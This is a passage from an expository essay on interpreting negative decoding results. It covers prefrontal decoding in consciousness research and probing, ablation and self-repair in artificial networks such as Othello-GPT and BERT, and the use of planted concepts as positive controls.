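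Pointers could explain why category was decodable and orientation was not. Suppose faces and objects are stored in different visual areas, and a pointer specifies only the area. The prefrontal cortex would then be in one state for faces and another for objects, so a classifier could tell them apart. A face turned left and a face turned right would have the same pointer, so no classifier could distinguish them from prefrontal activity, even with a perfect recording of every neuron.

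This version makes a risky prediction, and recordings from monkeys seem to count against it. Prefrontal neurons distinguish upward from downward motion, although the same visual areas process both. A defender could reply that a pointer specifies a small group of neurons instead of a whole area. But if one pointer leads to the neurons for upward motion and another to those for downward motion, a classifier can decode the direction from the pointers, and it is hard to say how a pointer differs from a copy. To be testable, a pointer theory has to state how precisely its pointers specify neurons.

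Decoding also can't show whether the prefrontal cortex holds a coarse pointer or isn't involved, since orientation would be undecodable either way. To find out, researchers would have to disturb the prefrontal cortex and see whether experience changes.

| Role of the prefrontal cortex | Orientation, from a good sample of single neurons | Disrupting the prefrontal cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Holds a copy of what is seen | decodable | changes what the person experiences |
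| Holds a coarse pointer to it | not decodable | changes what the person experiences |
| Not needed for seeing | not decodable, unless the person also thinks about orientation | leaves visual experience intact |

Evidence on disruption is mixed. Block cites a survey of patients whose doctors electrically stimulated the prefrontal cortex. With a few exceptions, such as smells, stimulation did not disturb what the patients were experiencing, for example their view of the doctor's face. If experience depends on prefrontal pointers, one might expect stimulation to weaken or redirect them. Block acknowledges that this is another null result and should be treated with caution, since stimulation could have affected the patients' ability to report a change.

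Dehaene cites a study of 15 patients with damage to the left prefrontal cortex. They had more difficulty than healthy people in seeing digits that were quickly followed by other shapes, even after the researchers accounted for how well they could name the digits. This suggests that the region contributes to conscious vision, but the result is consistent with the region holding either a pointer to the visual content or a copy of it. The patients' vision was also impaired but not abolished.

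Dehaene has not accepted the pointer defence. In the same lecture, he says that the prefrontal cortex should contain a code for every conscious feature. A failure to decode orientation therefore counts against the theory he defends, to the extent that the recordings could have detected the code.

### Thinking about what one sees

Block also argues that successful decoding from the prefrontal cortex does little to support workspace theory. A person who sees a face may also notice that it is a face, categorise it or think about it. The prefrontal cortex is involved in thought, so a classifier applied to its activity could be decoding the thought instead of the visual experience. Researchers call such activity post-perceptual processing.

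Asking people not to report what they see reduces the problem but does not remove it. In one type of experiment, monkeys have no task while each eye sees stripes moving in a different direction. Their perception alternates between the two directions, and researchers infer the current one from their eye movements. Prefrontal activity changes with the perceived direction. Block calls this the "bored monkey" problem, because an animal with nothing else to do may well be thinking about the stripes. Critics reply that a bored monkey is unlikely to have the same thoughts every time. Block answers that the brain may categorise a stimulus automatically.

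The experiment with ten pictures a second was meant to prevent such thoughts by quickly replacing each picture. Block objects that the earliest prefrontal signals, about 60 milliseconds after a picture appears, are probably unconscious. He also thinks the brain can keep processing one picture while it starts on the next.

His main evidence comes from an EEG experiment by Sergent and colleagues, who played vowels hidden in noise. When people had to identify the vowels, widespread brain activity between 250 and 700 milliseconds predicted whether they reported hearing one. In other sessions the vowels were irrelevant, and the researchers sometimes asked people what was on their mind. Only 19% of the answers were "the sound", but that answer was more common after widespread activity. The activity could therefore reflect thinking about the sound and not just hearing it.

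Block suggests that people may also have heard vowels that did not produce the widespread activity. At some noise levels, they identified about 95% of the vowels when that was their task, yet in the other sessions they mostly said that something else was on their mind. This suggestion is weaker, because people who can identify a vowel when they listen for it may fail to hear it while doing arithmetic.

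Post-perceptual processing could explain the consortium's results without an undetectable code or a pointer. Whether an image showed a face or a letter mattered in the task, and faces are interesting even when irrelevant to it, but participants had no reason to think about orientation. Ferrante and colleagues tested the classifiers across tasks to reduce this problem, but they concede that participants may still have engaged with the categories when the categories were irrelevant.

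### Revising a theory after a null result

If workspace theorists adopt pointers, they can no longer treat earlier decoding successes as support for their theory. Suppose, for illustration, that prefrontal decoding succeeds 80% of the time if the cortex holds a copy of what is seen, and still succeeds 40% of the time if it doesn't, because people often think about what they see. A success then doubles the odds in favour of a copy, and a failure cuts them to a third. If the pointer version predicts success 40% of the time whether it is true or false, neither result changes its odds.

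Theorists can reasonably change a theory after a null result. Ferrante and colleagues expected that theorists might revise their claims about brain areas while keeping the central idea, which for workspace theory is global broadcasting. The change is worthwhile if the new version predicts something that could turn out to be false. A pointer theory can do this if it states in advance which contents share an address and what should happen when researchers disrupt the pointers. Block lists how to find pointers in the prefrontal cortex as an open question, so the theory does not yet meet this standard.

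The prediction about a second ignition has already changed in emphasis. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) states that ignition when a stimulus disappears is not a direct prediction, because it should occur only if the subject notices the disappearance. According to Dehaene, the Cogitate protocol published in 2023 already included that condition, so it is not simply an excuse invented afterwards. But the experiment did not measure whether people noticed the disappearance, so it could not distinguish a failure of the theory from a lapse of attention.

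### Planned experiments on monkeys and mice

Gibbons and colleagues plan to test both theories in macaques and mice with Neuropixels probes, thin electrodes that record many individual neurons. The animals will respond to some clearly visible or audible stimuli and ignore others. The researchers will record from prefrontal, parietal and sensory areas, and collect data until the Bayes factor reaches at least 10.

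On the question of where content is represented, workspace theory passes if stimuli are decodable from both prefrontal and parietal cortex. Integrated information theory passes if decoding is more accurate from parietal or sensory areas than from prefrontal cortex. Both theories can therefore pass, for example if decoding accuracy is 70% in prefrontal cortex and 95% in sensory areas.

These recordings avoid the main weakness of the human study because they do not combine thousands of neurons into one signal. If researchers could decode nothing from hundreds of prefrontal neurons about stimuli that an animal clearly perceived, Dehaene's version of workspace theory would be much harder to defend. But the probes will sample only a small share of the neurons, and successful decoding could still reflect processing that happens after perception.

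The researchers will also disturb the prefrontal cortex, with electrical stimulation in macaques and with light that silences neurons in genetically modified mice. Workspace theory passes the test if decoding from parietal cortex changes in macaques and gets worse in mice. Integrated information theory passes if stimuli remain decodable from parietal or sensory areas. Again, both theories can pass if accuracy falls but stays above chance.

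This test goes beyond correlation, but it measures what a classifier can decode from the rest of the brain, not what the animal experiences. If experience depends on prefrontal pointers, silencing them could end the experience while leaving the visual information decodable. Workspace theory would then fail the agreed test even though the prefrontal cortex was necessary for consciousness. To detect such a case, researchers would also need a measure of perception that did not depend on the silenced prefrontal neurons.

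## Negative probe results in artificial networks

In an artificial neural network, researchers can record every unit, whereas electrodes in a brain reach only a small sample. The units are simple and arranged in layers, and each unit's output, its activation, is a number the computer calculates whenever it runs the network. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes this situation as almost the opposite of most causal research. Researchers know every connection exactly, can read all the variables at once and can change any of them. But the variables have no obvious meaning, so researchers still have to decode them. They call a decoder trained on activations a probe.

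### Which causes of failure remain

| Cause of failure in brains | In an artificial network |
|---|---|
| The instrument averages over many neurons | disappears, unless the researcher averages the activations |
| Nobody recorded from the right place | disappears, unless the researcher records only some layers |
| Measurement noise | disappears, because the same input gives the same activations |
| Too few trials | remains when labelled examples are scarce |
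| A format the classifier cannot read | remains |
| A label that does not match the system's own variable | remains |
| The wrong moment | remains, as the choice of layer and position in the text |
| Information that is present but unused | remains |

A researcher gains nothing by repeating an input to a network without noise, but she still needs many different inputs. A linear probe on a layer of 4,096 units has 4,096 weights, so 200 labelled examples may be too few to train it well. Software can label millions of sentences for grammar, so this is mainly a problem for rare concepts with only a few dozen clear examples.

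The problem of timing takes a different form in language models, where a probe may read activations at the wrong word. Most language models are transformers, which compute a separate set of activations for every word or part of a word in a text, layer by layer. When a transformer processes a later word, it can use the activations for earlier ones, so it need not copy information forward until the information is useful. A probe that reads only the activations for the last word can therefore miss information still available at an earlier word, much as a classifier can miss an unattended memory that the brain holds elsewhere.

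The data processing inequality applies to the layers of a network too, provided one counts all the positions in the text together.

### Matching the probe to the question

*Probing artificial neural networks* argues that researchers should choose a probe to suit their question, and lists five questions they commonly ask. Some call for a decoder, which predicts the feature from the activations, and others for an encoder, which does the reverse. The last column of the table extends this reasoning to probes that fail.

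| Question | Suitable probe | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Can anything predict the feature from the activations? | a decoder of any complexity | the information is absent, if the probe had enough data |
| Which of two sets of features better matches the activations? | an encoder | the feature accounts for little of the activity, but the network may still use it |
| Which activations should an intervention change? | either | the researcher has no target yet |
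| Can the next part of the network easily use the feature? | a decoder that imitates the next part | the feature is not in the format that this part needs, if the imitation is good |
| Does the network arrange the feature in a simple way? | a probe that assumes one particular arrangement | that arrangement is wrong, and another may fit |

Only the first question is directly about absence, and the probe suited to it is the hardest to train. Most published probes are linear, so their failures are evidence about the last two questions. Even for those questions, a linear probe is an imperfect test of what the next layer can use, because most layers transform their input nonlinearly.

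### Othello-GPT

A study using the board game Othello shows that a linear probe can fail even when the network represents the information linearly. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move traps some of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. It had to predict the next move from only the list of squares played so far, without being shown the board. On games it had not seen, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, down from 93.29% before training.

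The researchers then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly and nonlinear ones did well, so the researchers concluded that any representation of the board did not have a simple linear form. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same network with different labels, which marked whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours").

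| Probe | Labels | Error rate, from best to worst layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 20.4–23.1% |
| Linear, on an untrained network | black, white, empty | 26.7–28.9% |
| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 1.7–11.3% |
| Nonlinear, on an untrained network | black, white, empty | 25.4–26.4% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 0.4–9.1% |

The first linear probe had probably learned which squares were occupied and very little about their colours. It made fewer errors than a probe that always answers "empty", which is wrong 47% of the time. But it did hardly better than a probe that recognises every empty square and guesses the colour of the others at random, which would be wrong on half of the 47% that are occupied, or 23.5% of all squares.

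The reason is the two-unit problem again. Let m be +1 for a disc of mine and −1 for one of yours, and let t be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The colour of the disc, with +1 for black, is then

c = m × t.

A linear probe can read m and t separately but cannot multiply them. A nonlinear probe can multiply them, which explains why it succeeded. If Li and colleagues had trained a linear probe only on positions where black was about to move, "black" and "mine" would have meant the same thing, and the probe should have succeeded.

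Both representations passed a causal test. Li and colleagues changed the activations until the nonlinear probe classified one square as a different colour, then checked whether the network's predicted moves were legal on the altered board. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding a single vector at each layer. Without an intervention, the predictions averaged 2.72 errors relative to the altered board. The nonlinear method reduced this to 0.12 and the linear one to 0.10.

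Later studies support the existence of a board representation. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe for "mine" and "yours" works even in a one-layer network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and concluded that all seven learned the board layout.

Othello-GPT also shows why the choice of layer matters. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of a game, the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board first became decodable. A researcher who probed only that earlier layer might have concluded that the network did not track the board. But changing the board representation late in the game changed the moves. The researchers suspect that the network has several ways to find legal moves and uses simpler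 ones when few squares are left.

### Features that a network uses equally but represents unequally

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to output several features of the same input. In the simplest experiment, the input was a list of 32 ones and zeros. The easy feature was the value of one entry, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The network learned to output both with perfect accuracy on new inputs.

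The researchers examined the layer just before the output, where the network had already computed both features and only had to read them out. According to *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the activations and the hard one only about 5%. To confirm that the network used both, the researchers in the 2024 study pushed the activations along one feature's direction. This reversed the network's answers about that feature for every input and left its answers about the other unchanged, unless the push was very large.

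Part of the gap arose because the network learned the easy feature first. When the researchers trained it on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed. Another part arose because a network can compute a complex feature in several ways, so the relevant activity is spread over more directions. Rare features also explained less variance than common ones. However, some image networks represented shape more strongly than colour, even though colour was easier to learn.

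Many common methods prioritise whatever varies most. Principal component analysis, for example, summarises activations by the few directions with the greatest variance. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top two directions, the network's accuracy on the easy feature was still perfect, but its accuracy on the hard one was at chance until they kept at least four. A researcher who plotted only the top two would see no sign of a feature the network used on every input.

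A linear probe trained on the right label should not have this problem, given enough examples, because the network's own output layer is linear and decodes the hard feature without error. The problem arises in methods that treat variance as a measure of importance, including the encoder in the table of questions.

In a brain, however, low variance also makes a feature harder for trained classifiers to decode, because recording adds noise. Suppose one feature has ten times the variance of another and the instrument adds the same noise to both. If a classifier decodes the high-variance feature with 75% accuracy, it decodes the low-variance one with about 58%. A test with 40 trials would detect the high-variance feature about 95% of the time and the low-variance one about 25% of the time, even if the brain relied on both equally.

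The same bias affects comparisons between systems. Researchers often compare two networks, or a network and a brain, by checking whether both represent the same inputs as similar. By this measure, a network trained on both features looked much like one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. A poor match is therefore weak evidence that a system does not compute something.

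Lampinen and colleagues also describe an extreme case, homomorphic encryption, which computes with encrypted data without decrypting it. Every intermediate result is encrypted too, so a system can use information that no simple probe could read at any stage. The technique is too slow for many practical purposes, and the researchers suggest that similar practical limits may push trained networks towards simpler formats.

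### Information that a network keeps but does not need

Probes can also succeed on information that is useless to the network. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version, every training sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then probed the networks for the tense of other sentences. For one type of network, the probe was 82.8% accurate, compared with 82.9% when the network was trained on the same number of sentences in mixed tenses. Guessing would give 50%.

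Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which other researchers had trained on ordinary text. When the networks started from random vectors instead, accuracy in the same comparison fell to 63.1% and 63.8%. In another experiment, the researchers inserted the letter *c* at random into half of a set of artificial strings. The letter was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Networks with fewer units retained less of this unneeded information.

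Ravichander and colleagues conclude that a negative probe result "can be more meaningful than a positive one". For example, suppose there is a 50% chance that a network uses tense, and a probe for tense succeeds 95% of the time if the network uses it and 80% of the time if it does not. By Bayes' theorem, a success raises the probability that the network uses tense only to 54%, while a failure lowers it to 20%. But if the probe succeeds only 82% of the time when the network uses tense, a failure lowers the probability only to 47%. A negative result is therefore meaningful only if the probe is sensitive, and their experiments do not measure how often probes miss information that a network needs.

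### Removing a property

To find out whether a network uses a property, researchers can remove it and see what changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, an early language model that predicts words from their context. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict a property, such as whether a word begins a phrase.
2. Remove the part of the activations that the probe used. For a single direction **w** of length one, this means replacing each activation vector **x** with **x** − (**w**·**x**)**w**.
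3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common answer.
4. Let the model predict words from the altered activations.

Removing any directions can cause damage, so the researchers also removed the same number of random ones as a control. They applied the method to the final layer, with the words visible to the model. Before any removal, BERT identified about 94% of the words correctly.

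| Property removed | Accuracy of the probe (most common answer) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
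| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The model evidently used parts of speech, since removing them did far more damage than removing random directions. The drop to 7.1% after removing grammatical relations is weaker evidence that the model used them, because removing random directions did almost as much damage. Phrase boundaries were easy to decode, but removing them did no harm. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use boundaries in an earlier layer and no longer need them in the last one.

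The result for phrase boundaries also depended on the task. When the researchers hid the word that BERT had to predict, removing the starts of phrases lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and removing the ends lowered it to 56.2%. Random removal lowered it by less than half a percentage point. These effects are small, but a researcher who tested the model only with visible words would have missed them.

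Removal can also leave the information in place, because the procedure deletes only what a linear probe can detect. In the two-unit example, a linear probe performs at chance from the start, so the procedure would stop before removing anything. The network's behaviour would not change, and the researcher might conclude that the network did not need the information.

For the same reason, one premise of *Amnesic Probing* is too strong. Elazar and colleagues write that if a probe does no better than guessing, the information "cannot be used by the model". In Othello-GPT, linear probes could decode almost nothing about whether discs were black or white, yet the network represented the colour of every disc relative to the player and used it to choose moves. The premise holds only if the probe can decode every format that the rest of the network can use.

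### Later components that compensate

A null result can also follow a successful removal. McGrath and colleagues studied a seven-billion-parameter language model as it completed factual statements, such as which sport an athlete played. They replaced the output of one attention layer, the part of a transformer that gathers information from other words, with its output for an unrelated statement. They then measured the score the model gave its original answer.

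When a layer was removed, later layers changed in response. Sometimes another attention layer contributed more to the answer, and some late layers that normally lower the score of the leading answer lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two effects together restored about 70% of the loss, so removing a layer that normally added 2 points to the score would lower it by only about 0.6 points. The researchers named this the Hydra effect and warned against assuming that a component is unimportant because removing it has little effect.

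The experiments on LIP suggest that brains can compensate too, but a network does so within a single calculation and without any learning. The model was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off units, so it had not learned this response as a defence against missing parts.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same self-repair in several families of models when they removed individual attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. They used ordinary text instead of factual statements. The repair was incomplete and varied greatly from word to word, and sometimes the correct answer's score rose above its original value.

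Some of the repair does not come from a backup component at all. Before producing its output, a transformer rescales its activations to a standard size. A removed head often pointed in the same direction as the others, so removing it makes the total smaller, and the rescaling then enlarges what is left. If S is the size before removal and S′ the size afterwards, the change in the score is

(S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in the head's own contribution.

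Suppose the original score is 15, the head contributes 0.3 and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.306, so the score falls by only 0.006. A two per cent change in scale therefore makes the head's contribution seem almost zero. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for about 30% of the repair.

Researchers can detect compensation far more easily in an artificial network than in a brain. In a network, they can remove a component while holding everything after it at its original values, which a brain experiment cannot do. This measures the component's direct effect on the output. A large direct effect suggests compensation if removing the component has little effect when later components are free to respond. Researchers need both measurements because the direct effect alone misses components that matter only through their influence on later ones.

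Interventions also share a limit with probes. Lampinen and colleagues point out that researchers usually choose what to change using methods that favour strong signals. Researchers can use interventions to confirm that a feature they have found matters, but not that they have found all the features that matter.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

A more ambitious intervention tests whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. The researcher runs the network on one input, copies the activations that supposedly hold one of the algorithm's variables, and inserts them while the network processes another input. The swap counts as a success if the output changes as it would under the algorithm. Because the variable may be spread over many units, the researcher first trains a map that rearranges the activations so that the variable has its own set of coordinates.

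Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if this map can be arbitrarily complex, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for the task. The proof's main assumptions are that each layer preserves all the information about the input, that each layer can produce every possible output, and that the network solves the task.

In practice, the method worked even on networks that could not solve the task. In one experiment, language models had to complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. With a flexible map, the swaps succeeded 100% of the time in models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The algorithm was in the map rather than the network, as in the example of software that recognises objects from a recording of the retina.

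Researchers still have to decide which formats to consider, so they face the same trade-off between restricted and flexible methods as with ordinary decoders.

However, the complexity of the map was informative, because simpler maps became sufficient as one of the language models learned the task. A linear map came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. The theorem also shows that a perfect map exists, but not that a researcher can find one from limited data or that it will work on new inputs.

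### Planted concepts as positive controls

In an artificial network, a researcher can measure a probe's sensitivity instead of guessing it. She trains a known concept into copies of the network, runs the same probe on each copy and counts the copies in which the probe finds it.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a negative probe result for one natural concept is convincing. She plants 20 similar concepts, one in each of 20 copies of the network, and rewards each copy for using its concept. She checks that the copies use the concepts correctly on new inputs and that changing the relevant activations changes their answers. The probe then finds 18 of the 20 concepts, so its estimated sensitivity is 0.90. It also gives one false positive on 20 copies without planted concepts, a rate of 0.05.

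If the natural concept had a 0.5 probability of being present before the test, the negative result lowers that to about 0.10. But twenty copies are a small sample, so the true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 0.72, which would leave the probability at 0.23. She could narrow this range with more copies, as far as her computing budget allowed.

This sensitivity already includes m, the chance that a representation leaves a trace the method can detect, so researchers can disagree only about whether the planted concepts are similar enough to the natural one.

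Lampinen and colleagues in effect planted two concepts in a network, an easy feature and a hard one, and the network used both perfectly. A method that keeps only the top two directions of variance has a sensitivity close to 100% for the easy feature and close to zero for the hard one. A researcher who planted only easy concepts would therefore greatly overestimate the chance of finding a hard one.

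A planted concept should therefore be about as complex as the natural one and appear about as often in the training data. Features learned late tend to have a weaker representation, so a concept added after the main training could lead the control to underestimate the probe's sensitivity to a concept that the network learned early. Intensive training on one concept may instead produce an unusually strong signal, and the control would then overestimate the probe's sensitivity.

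The copies should also have the same size and design as the original network, since small networks retain less information and different designs favour different features. The researcher should probe the same layers and positions with the same number of labelled examples. If she has only 50 examples of the natural concept, she should train the probe for the planted one on only 50 as well.

Even a well-matched control can't reveal that a researcher has the wrong label for a natural concept, because she defines the planted concept and so knows its correct label. In Othello-GPT, a linear probe could tell whether a square was occupied, and someone might have used this as a positive control for a probe for black and white. The control would have passed, but the colour probe would still have failed because the network represented pieces as "mine" and "yours". To measure this risk, a researcher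 could plant a concept in one form and ask a colleague who doesn't know the form to look for it.

### A negative result from 2025

In one experiment, Sutter and colleagues got a null result that these standards help to assess. A small network received four vectors of four numbers each. The task was to determine whether the first two were equal and whether the last two were equal, then report whether the two answers matched. The network's output was almost always correct.

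The researchers tried to match the network to three algorithms. Two of them stored the result of a comparison, such as whether the first two vectors were equal. With a flexible map, swaps for these two algorithms succeeded almost every time in all three layers. The third algorithm stored the first vector itself. Its swaps succeeded only about 50% of the time, which is about as good as guessing on a yes-or-no task, whether the map was flexible, linear or absent.

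At first sight, this is a strong negative result. The researchers could read every activation without noise, allowed for a nonlinear format, searched every layer, and intervened on the network instead of only decoding from it. The same method also worked for other variables in the same network, which looks like an excellent positive control.

But the control was much easier than the target. The result of a comparison is a single yes or no, while the first vector consists of four numbers that can take many values, so a map may have enough capacity to isolate the result but not the vector. Further tests by Sutter and colleagues suggest that this happened, since the network's activations did seem to contain the first vector. If this network meets the assumptions of their theorem, a perfect map exists, so the failure must come from the search for the map.

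The 50% is therefore poor evidence that the network had discarded the first vector. A fairer control would be a second network of the same size, trained to report the first vector along with its answer. If the same kind of map also failed on that network, its failure on the original network would be no reason to doubt that the original network held the vector.
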